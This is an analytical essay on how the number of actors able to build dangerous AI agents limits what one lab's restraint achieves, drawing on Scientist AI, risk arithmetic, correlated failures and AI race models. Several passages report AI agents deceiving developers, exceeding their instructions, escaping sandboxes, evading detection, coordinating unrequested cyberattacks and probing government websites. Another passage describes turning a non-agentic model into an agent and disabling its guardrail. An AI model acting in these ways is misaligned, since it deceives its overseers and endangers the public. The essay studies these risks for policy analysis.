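# How the number of actors able to build dangerous AI agents affects what one developer's restraint can achieve

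## The restraint problem and who counts as a builder

A developer exercises unilateral restraint when it decides not to build a dangerous AI system even though it has no assurance that others will hold back too. The issue is most acute for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on how many others could build the same agent, and that number is harder to determine than it seems.

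Suppose a lab has the money, chips and staff to build an agent that could run a large company's computer systems unattended. Its tests suggest that the agent would lie to the people in charge of it, so the lab drops the project. Eight months later, a second lab with looser tests or more willingness to take risks builds and sells much the same agent. The first lab has avoided doing the harm itself and may have delayed the dangerous agent by eight months, but it has lost customers and has not prevented the agent from being built.

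In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a system does what its developers intend). It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Some users promptly promised to switch to the rival developer Anthropic. Jackson thinks Anthropic might want to take advantage of any delay, and sees "huge incentives" for the trailing companies, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, to push past safety concerns. The episode doesn't establish that any rival released something worse, but it does show that a developer that holds back a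 model risks losing users to its rivals.

OpenAI had reason to worry. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that had, over the preceding months, escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused its most advanced training that summer after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. OpenAI paused training again in late September after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That same week, President Trump declined to make other developers stop, saying the United States would not be "putting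 on brakes" and citing its lead over China.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

### Scientist AI and what its authors concede

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a powerful non-agentic system that explains the world and assigns probabilities to statements, without goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model generates cause-and-effect theories that could explain the observed data. An inference machine then estimates the probability that Y is the answer to a question X by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its probability given the data. In simplified form, P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over all the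 theories. The paper proposes three uses. Human scientists could use the system as a research tool. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. And it could help researchers find out whether, and how, anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

The case for Scientist AI's safety rests on an analysis of agency. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world), and that removing any one of these deals with most of the danger of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but can output only probabilities. Its training objective has a single correct probability for each question, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. It also has no memory between queries in which a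 goal could persist. A theory inside the world model could contain a hidden goal, but the extra instructions would make the theory longer, and longer theories are exponentially less probable. Ten extra bits would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system looks at any data. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the related argument that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. These arguments describe an ideal that a real neural network would only approximate, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an open part of their research plan.

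If the design works, it protects against accidents in the lab that adopts it but does not constrain the rival lab. Bengio and colleagues concede near the end of the paper that somebody hostile could convert an AI built without agency into a dangerous agent. They add that regulations and treaties can reduce such risks but "cannot remove them entirely".

A user can turn Scientist AI into an agent without retraining it. The user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer with outside software, feeds the results back in as new observations, and asks again. The paper's technical defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that withholds an answer when it estimates too high a risk of harm. That seems sound as long as the user can't switch off the second copy, which is a fair assumption for a service run by a careful lab but not for a stolen system. The paper stresses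 that technical solutions won't be enough without law and international agreement. It also gives defence against a rogue system as one motive for eventually building a safe superintelligent agent, so even the leading proposal for AI without agency leaves room for an agent because of what other people might build.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, usually text, into an output. What it does depends on its weights, an enormous list of numbers stored in files. Training sets these numbers: computers process large amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well on some objective, such as predicting the next word. Developers usually follow this with a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, that teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Running the model,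 or "inference", means passing new inputs through the finished weights without changing them.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs far more than running it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training one takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs. Running the trained model takes only a few. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who obtains these files avoids the cost of training.

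A model on its own produces an output and stops. To turn it into an agent, someone adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the goal and the current situation, carries out the action the model proposes, and reports the result. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even with a language model that hasn't been trained to pursue goals. If the input text describes someone with a goal, the model writes what that person would presumably write. So even if a developer leaves goals out of a model, someone else can add one.

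### Three counts of builders

In the restraint problem, a builder is anyone who can put a dangerous agent into operation, by any route. Some routes are so much harder than others that the question "how many builders are there?" has at least three answers.

The smallest group is the trainers, who can train their own model from scratch at or near the frontier. Jackson's article names five American companies in the race: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. Barnett treats the United States and China as the two primary actors, so Chinese labs lengthen the list, but it is still short.

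Many more people can modify a trained model than can train one. With the model's weights, some chips and some skill, they can fine-tune away the refusals the developer put in or add abilities the developer left out. They may have the weights because the developer published them, as with an open-weight model, or because someone stole them. Either way, the spread is hard to reverse. Barnett notes that even if only a limited group received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

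The largest group can only run an existing model as an agent. Some download published weights and use them unaltered. Others pay a provider, a trainer that sells access to its model over the internet and keeps the weights private. A provider's customers can write any scaffold they like but can't modify the model, and the provider can refuse their requests or close their accounts. "Operator" here means anyone who turns another party's model into an agent, whether or not they modify it first.

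These groups are nested, since anyone who can train a model can also modify one, and anyone who can modify one can run it. But their relative sizes can change suddenly. When a lab publishes the weights of its best model, many people who could previously only rent such a model can modify it, while the number who can train one stays the same.

Much disagreement about restraint comes from switching between the counts. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", his examples are about trainers: what safeguards a developer installs, how carefully it trains, and whether it will hold a model back. The hostile actor who converts a Scientist AI into an agent is an operator, and may never have trained anything. A treaty that caps the size of training runs would bind trainers but do nothing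 about people who already hold a dangerous model. Barnett favours stopping dangerous training because, once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor every small cluster capable of running it, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it called off the release, and Jackson reports that the company will keep using the same base model for future versions. Withholding the model kept the public from operating it, but the model still exists. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a lab that regrets training a model can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

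### The danger threshold

All three counts depend on what kind of agent is being built. Huge numbers of people can build an agent that books flights, but the counts that matter are relative to a danger threshold, the capability above which an agent could cause catastrophic harm.

Where to draw that line is disputed, and the choice greatly affects how many builders there are. Barnett sets a low threshold, counting as "catastrophically dangerous" any system that could do such harm directly, could substantially help to develop one that would, or could be modified into either. On that definition, a lab that automates AI research counts as a builder even if its system would never hurt anyone itself. A definition limited to direct harm gives fewer builders at any given date.

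Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined capability levels that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Regulators have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, required reporting above 10^26. The MAIAM paper argues that all these rules govern what developers do as capability rises but barely address who downstream may obtain it.

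A cutoff based on computation also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If crossing the danger threshold took 100,000 GPUs today, then two years later a training run of the same length would need about 11,000 at the slow rate and fewer than 30 at the fast one. The number of actors able to do that training would differ greatly between the two cases. The danger threshold also applies to the whole agent, so a model that was harmless at release can cross it later, when someone writes a better scaffold or lets the model run longer on each problem.

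A count of builders therefore needs a date as well as a threshold. For the same threshold, the count might be zero this year, two labs next year, six the year after, and many thousands of operators in the week that one of the six publishes its weights. Even the current count can't simply be looked up. Barnett thinks that nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system is capable enough to set off catastrophically dangerous development, and that the world may learn where a threshold was only after passing it.

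### Two opposed claims

Bengio and colleagues hold that global coordination is the only way out of the race. They hope that safe systems would make coordination easier, because countries could then have most of the benefits of AI without the agents. In an invited talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio adds that such systems could monitor untrusted agents. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier at once, which is compatible with this approach. Together, these ideas imply that a few safe systems, plus coordination among the leading labs, could be enough. That can be true only if the leading labs account for nearly all the builders above the danger threshold, and continue to do so for long enough to matter.

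The opposing claim is that one lab's design choices are irrelevant when there are many independent builders, because one of them will build the dangerous agent whatever the careful lab does. Amodei (2026) makes a related geopolitical argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says that not building AI forgoes its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later he drew almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that when there are many actors, how each one builds "matters enormously". The two positions are compatible, because a lab's care reduces the risk from its own systems however many other labs there are, but its effect on the total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from the lab.

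In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio rejects the argument that America must win the AI race against China, or one company against another, on the grounds that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. That is a good reply to a lab that says the world will be better off if it wins, but it doesn't address the claim that another builder will make the agent regardless. Whether that claim is right depends on how many builders there are.

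## How total risk grows with the number of independent builders

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists proliferation among the factors that make a loss of control over AI more likely, because it adds actors who can do frontier development and makes a coordinated pause harder. More builders fairly obviously means more risk, but it is less clear how much more, or how much risk one builder can remove by abstaining.

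### Independent builders

Suppose that N builders each put a dangerous agent into operation, and that each agent has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, whatever happens with the others. One builder avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one builder abstains, N − 1 remain. Subtracting the new total from the old one gives the risk that the abstention removes:

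p(1 − p)^(N−1).

When one builder abstains, the total risk of catastrophe falls by that builder's own risk multiplied by the probability that none of the others causes a catastrophe, because abstaining doesn't help if another builder causes one anyway.

With p at 5% and three builders, the total risk is 14.3%, and one abstention removes 4.5 percentage points, nearly all of the 5 points that builder would add if it were the only one. With 50 builders, the total risk is 92.3%, and one abstention removes only 0.4 points.

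One developer's restraint loses its value when the combined risk from everyone else gets close to 100%, which takes either a great many builders or quite dangerous ones. Fifty builders aren't enough if each one's agents carry only a 0.1% risk. The total risk is then 4.9%, and one builder's abstention still removes 0.095 of the 0.1 percentage points it would remove if there were no other builders.

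The formula also counts only the first catastrophe. That is appropriate for human extinction, which can't happen twice, but other catastrophes could happen repeatedly, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. The expected number of those is N × p, and one builder's abstention lowers that number by p whether there are three builders or 50.

### How much time one withdrawal buys

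A builder that can't prevent a dangerous agent may still postpone it. Suppose each builder succeeds in getting one working at a constant rate of λ per year, so that a lone builder would take 1/λ years on average. The rates of independent builders add up, so the first of N builders succeeds after 1/(Nλ) years on average. If one withdraws, the average becomes 1/((N − 1)λ), and the difference is

1/(N(N − 1)λ).

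At λ = 0.1, the withdrawal of one builder delays the first dangerous agent by 20 months if there were three builders, and by about a day and a half if there were 50.

| Builders | Total risk (p = 5%) | Effect of one abstention on risk | Average wait for the first agent (λ = 0.1) | Delay from one withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 points | 10 years | Permanent |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4.5 points | 3 years 4 months | 20 months |
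| 10 | 40.1% | 3.2 points | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| 50 | 92.3% | 0.4 points | 2.4 months | 1.5 days |

The delay shrinks roughly with the square of N because the builder that withdraws would have come first only one time in N, and the more builders there are, the closer the runner-up is behind it. With 50 builders, withdrawing causes no delay in 49 cases out of 50 and a delay of about two and a half months in the other, for an average of a day and a half. A lab that knows it is well ahead can expect a much longer delay than the formula suggests, because withdrawing delays the agent by the lab's whole lead.

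Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the same arithmetic to argue that one more dangerous actor hardly matters. Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation with an engineered microbe, which gives civilisation a median lifetime of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist would shorten that lifetime by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, adding it would shorten the median lifetime by less than seven hours. The calculation is right, but by the same reasoning each of the 3,000 biologists hardly matters either, though together they create all the risk that existed before the superintelligence.

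### Unequal builders

Real builders aren't equally dangerous. If each has its own probability, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N),

and an abstention removes the abstainer's own risk multiplied by the probability that all the others are safe.

If nine careful builders each carry a 1% risk and one reckless builder carries a 30% risk, the total risk is 36.1%. If one careful builder abstains, the total falls to 35.4%, and if all nine abstain, it falls only to 30%. If the reckless builder alone abstains, it falls to 8.6%. This limits what unilateral restraint can achieve, because the builders most likely to volunteer are presumably the careful ones.

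Sotos offers a rule for converting unequal actors into equal ones. As long as nobody's yearly risk exceeds about 10%, an actor who is k times as dangerous as the rest counts as k actors. Sotos considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which counts as 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 cuts civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13, which rather undermines the claim that superintelligence is unimportant. Sotos replies that the world will have 50,000 such biologists before it has such a machine, but that is a forecast about biotechnology and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

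The average risk per builder can mislead too. If each of the ten builders in the example had the average risk of 3.9%, the total would be 32.8% instead of 36.1%. At the extreme, a single actor who is certain to trigger the catastrophe makes the total risk 100%, however careful everyone else is, as Sotos (2017) points out in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*.

### Builders that fail together

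All of these formulas assume that builders fail independently. Engineers have long worried about common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can defeat redundancy, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that are likely to share a cause of failure, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. AI builders look like such a group, because they pursue similar goals with similar methods, and operators who run the same open-weight model have nearly every relevant feature in common.

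In the extreme case, a method of building agents is either unsafe in everyone's hands or safe in everyone's hands. If the probability that it's unsafe is 5%, the total risk is 5% whether there are three builders or 50. This is much better than 92.3%, but it makes unilateral restraint useless. One builder's abstention removes nothing as long as anybody else goes ahead, and so do the abstentions of 49 builders out of 50. Only joint abstention removes the 5%. (In a power station, a shared cause makes things worse, because one working pump is enough to keep the reactor cool. Among builders, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, so for a given p it's better if the failures coincide.)

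There is decent evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it. They ran a million tests. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of them, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the versions had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers.

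Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75^20) expected if the firms' rankings had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

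These are wrong answers rather than catastrophes, and many of the models are now old. A closer comparison would look at whether safety methods fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an exploratory analysis of this question, argues that failures of different alignment techniques may be correlated, so two labs could use different techniques and still fail in the same circumstances.

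The truth is probably between full independence and a single shared flaw. Suppose about half of each builder's 5% risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from its own mistakes. With three builders, the total risk is 9.8%, and one builder abstaining removes 2.4 points, about half as much as in the independent case. With 50, the total is 73.4%, and one builder abstaining removes 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 under independence, because the other 49 are less certain to cause a catastrophe anyway.

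One agent's failed attempt at catastrophe can also warn the other builders. *Safety Cases* (2024), which concerns many AI systems inside one company, calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a "naive model" because developers may notice a failed attempt and react. If they shut everything down after the first attempt they catch, a catastrophe happens only if another attempt succeeds before then. The same reasoning limits the total risk from builders who go one after another. If each agent has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of a failed attempt that makes everybody stop, the total risk can't exceed 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, however many builders there are.

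A company can switch off all its own systems but not those of its rivals. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 did not bind other developers. A warning lowers the total risk only if the remaining builders act on it.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far p has been the chance that an agent goes wrong once somebody has built it. The number of builders also affects whether anybody builds it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people or organisations who all want what is best for the world, and any of whom could start a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate therefore effectively decides, and the larger the group, the more that estimate is likely to exceed the true value.

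In their model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus an independent error. If the project is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, or about 50% for four actors and 97% for 20. This is the same formula as before, but here p is the probability that an actor misjudges the project before the AI agent exists.

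The curse arises only if each actor can proceed despite the others' opposition and one actor proceeding is enough to produce the effect. The actors must also judge separately, make errors that aren't all the same, and act on their own judgement without allowing for others having considered the same question. They don't need to be selfish or generally biased towards optimism. The curse is reversed where anyone can block a project, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, and the most pessimistic actor then decides.

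Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. Rotblat at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat that had led him to speak.

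AI labs fit the model imperfectly because they also want money and prestige. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may be subject to the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". Strictly speaking, that is a different problem, because in the curse all actors are equally cautious and the one with the most mistaken estimate decides. An actor who cares less about the harm would go ahead even with a correct estimate, so sharing evidence with that actor wouldn't help. The AI race probably involves both problems.

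To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors make themselves less likely to act alone. They suggest three ways of doing this:

- **Share data and reasoning before deciding.** This may resolve the disagreement, though some disagreements survive full discussion, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share.
- **Demand stronger evidence.** Each actor asks what the project is worth on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed when the estimated value is above 0, but each of two actors should wait for 0.54 and each of four for 1.
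- **Defer to the group in action, even while disagreeing.** The group might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or have each member imagine how such a vote would go.

In the model, with five actors and a project worth −1, majority voting cuts the chance of a wrong decision to proceed from 58% when each acts alone to 3%. In practice, someone has to choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to actors who can carry out the project may exclude those who judged it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among AI builders, for example, would leave out labs that had already abstained from building.

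*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that the curse applies only to naive actors. A rational actor notices that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, which is evidence that the others think the project is bad. In the paper's example, 15 scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's private judgement is right 75% of the time. If they all naively follow their own judgements, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of being published. In the rational equilibrium, each scientist who favours publication publishes with a probability of only about 15%, and a harmful paper has a 43% chance of coming out. That chance stays about the same however large the group becomes. In this example, then, disaster doesn't become certain as the number of rational actors grows, but 43% is still very high, and a majority vote would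 bring it below 2%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who wrongly thinks a molecule is promising does little harm, because the molecule must go through years of drug trials before reaching patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare and extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

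Hornbein (2020) objects in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that unilateral action has mostly benefited the world and that a general norm of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of the history, including the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers though most others with access to them presumably disapproved. They suggest that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. Hornbein allows that some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but says the dangers there are widely understood. That seems a poor description of advanced AI, where builders disagree a great deal about how dangerous their systems are.

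### When "my choice makes no difference" is true

The claim is literally true in only two cases: when all the builders share the same flaw and at least one other builder goes ahead, or when someone else is certain to cause the catastrophe just as soon. Otherwise, abstaining removes some risk or delays the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, even a reduction of 0.4 percentage points in its probability means 32 million fewer expected deaths.

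One builder's withdrawal can have little effect on total risk even when withdrawal by many would greatly reduce it. If 50 independent builders each pose a 5% risk, the total risk is 92.3%. If they withdraw one at a time, the first withdrawal lowers the total by 0.4 percentage points and the last lowers it by 5. If 47 withdraw, the remaining three pose a combined risk of 14.3%. Because each withdrawal makes the next one more valuable, a lab that would achieve almost nothing by abstaining alone may have good reason to abstain if others will too.

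In these formulas, another builder either raises the total risk or leaves it unchanged, so they give a lab no reason to join in. A lab that justifies building by saying somebody else would do it anyway needs a further argument, for example that its agent will displace a more dangerous one. That argument works only if the lab's choice changes what other builders do, which the formulas exclude by holding N and everyone else's p fixed. In reality, competition may change how much care the others take, and they may copy a safe design if one exists.

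## How more competitors change the care each one takes

Safety work uses time, staff and chips that a builder could spend on finishing sooner, so each builder's risk, p, may depend on how many rivals there are. If p rises with each new rival, an extra builder adds its own risk and also raises everyone else's. The others' risk might also fall when one builder holds back, and restraint would then achieve more than a calculation based on independent risks would show.

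### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

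A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill mostly decides the race, and a low μ means a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (The authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.) If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε:

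- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

when μ is below en. When μ is at or above en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

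At μ = e = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. With more teams, each one is more likely to lose, so it has less reason to worry about what its AI would do if it won. Extra teams don't make cutting corners more effective, since ε/μ doesn't depend on n.

### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weaker teams take less care than stronger ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, or complete safety if x is at least k. The most capable team always wins. The total risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and (k/μ)^n/(n + 1) otherwise.

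If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, capped at 1. At that level, the runner-up would gain too little from winning to justify the extra danger of undercutting the leader. The total risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is at or above e, the total risk is that expression plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

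These are the risks at an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

Going from two teams to five lowers the risk in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks under private information, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But a team of any given weakness cuts more corners when it has four rivals instead of one. With two teams at μ = 4, the winner takes some risk if its capability is below 1.5, which happens 14% of the time, and the average risk is then 33%. With five teams the cutoff rises to 3 and the winner falls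 below it 24% of the time, but the average risk is then only 17%. The overall risk is therefore about 5% with two teams and 4% with five.

The exception holds only for a small number of teams. By the same formula, the risk at μ = 4 is lowest with three or four teams, at 3.1%, and rises to 6.4% with six teams and 34% with ten.

When every team's capability is public, adding teams does harm even at μ = 4, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. Today's labs are probably nearer to this case than to the private one, since they publish test scores with each release, although they can hide what they haven't released.

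The table also shows that ignorance of capabilities is safest, and Armstrong and colleagues consider such information itself a hazard. That conclusion depends partly on their assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that a lead only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may then compete less if they find they are far apart, or race harder if they find they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

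More competitors are not worse in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less reason to risk its survival for it. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends on how a race distributes its prize and its dangers, and the claim that competition erodes safety is too general.

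### Labs that choose their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how fast to develop AI while their spending on safety stays fixed. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

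Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the labs should accept another month of delay as long as V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. The prize goes to one of them in any case, so as a group they gain nothing from competing for it. A racing lab accepts the month only if V is at least

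Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

In the formula, labs have two reasons to race. Each lab ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other labs, which turns r into Nr. Each lab can also take the prize from N − 1 rivals, which adds the second term. With three labs and Gan's chosen values, a racing lab requires a hazard reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, 33 times the 0.25% that labs would require under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points.

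When three labs race, they put 50% of their computing power into research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. When they all follow the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

That rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which nearly halts the research at first. The labs still finish because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months they have about 2,900 times their starting amount. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, its best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

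Neither reason to race would by itself produce such speed. Without the contest, labs would put 0.33% of their computing power into research and face a 12% risk. If the contest remained but each lab counted the full hazard from its own research, they would put in 3.1% and face a 33% risk. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

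### Adding labs

Each extra lab raises the hazard reduction that every racing lab demands before it will accept a month of delay:

| | Reduction demanded per month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
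| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already put everything except the safety share into research.

In these figures, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from each lab going faster, not from there being more labs that could fail. Gan also tries assuming that each lab has a fixed hazard of its own. Each lab may then slow down somewhat once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, from one to five.

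Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Polborn also wrote the model with the opposite result, in which extra players reduce recklessness.

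In their model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public-policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. This would explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, but there are simpler possible explanations, such as that they don't believe their own warnings.

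Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical number of firms and raises it on the other. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, because the firms can then use them for safety as well as speed. At least in this model, a blanket restriction on chips could therefore make a small field of labs less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

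### One lab slowing down alone

In Gan's three-lab case, one lab restrains itself and the other two choose their best response:

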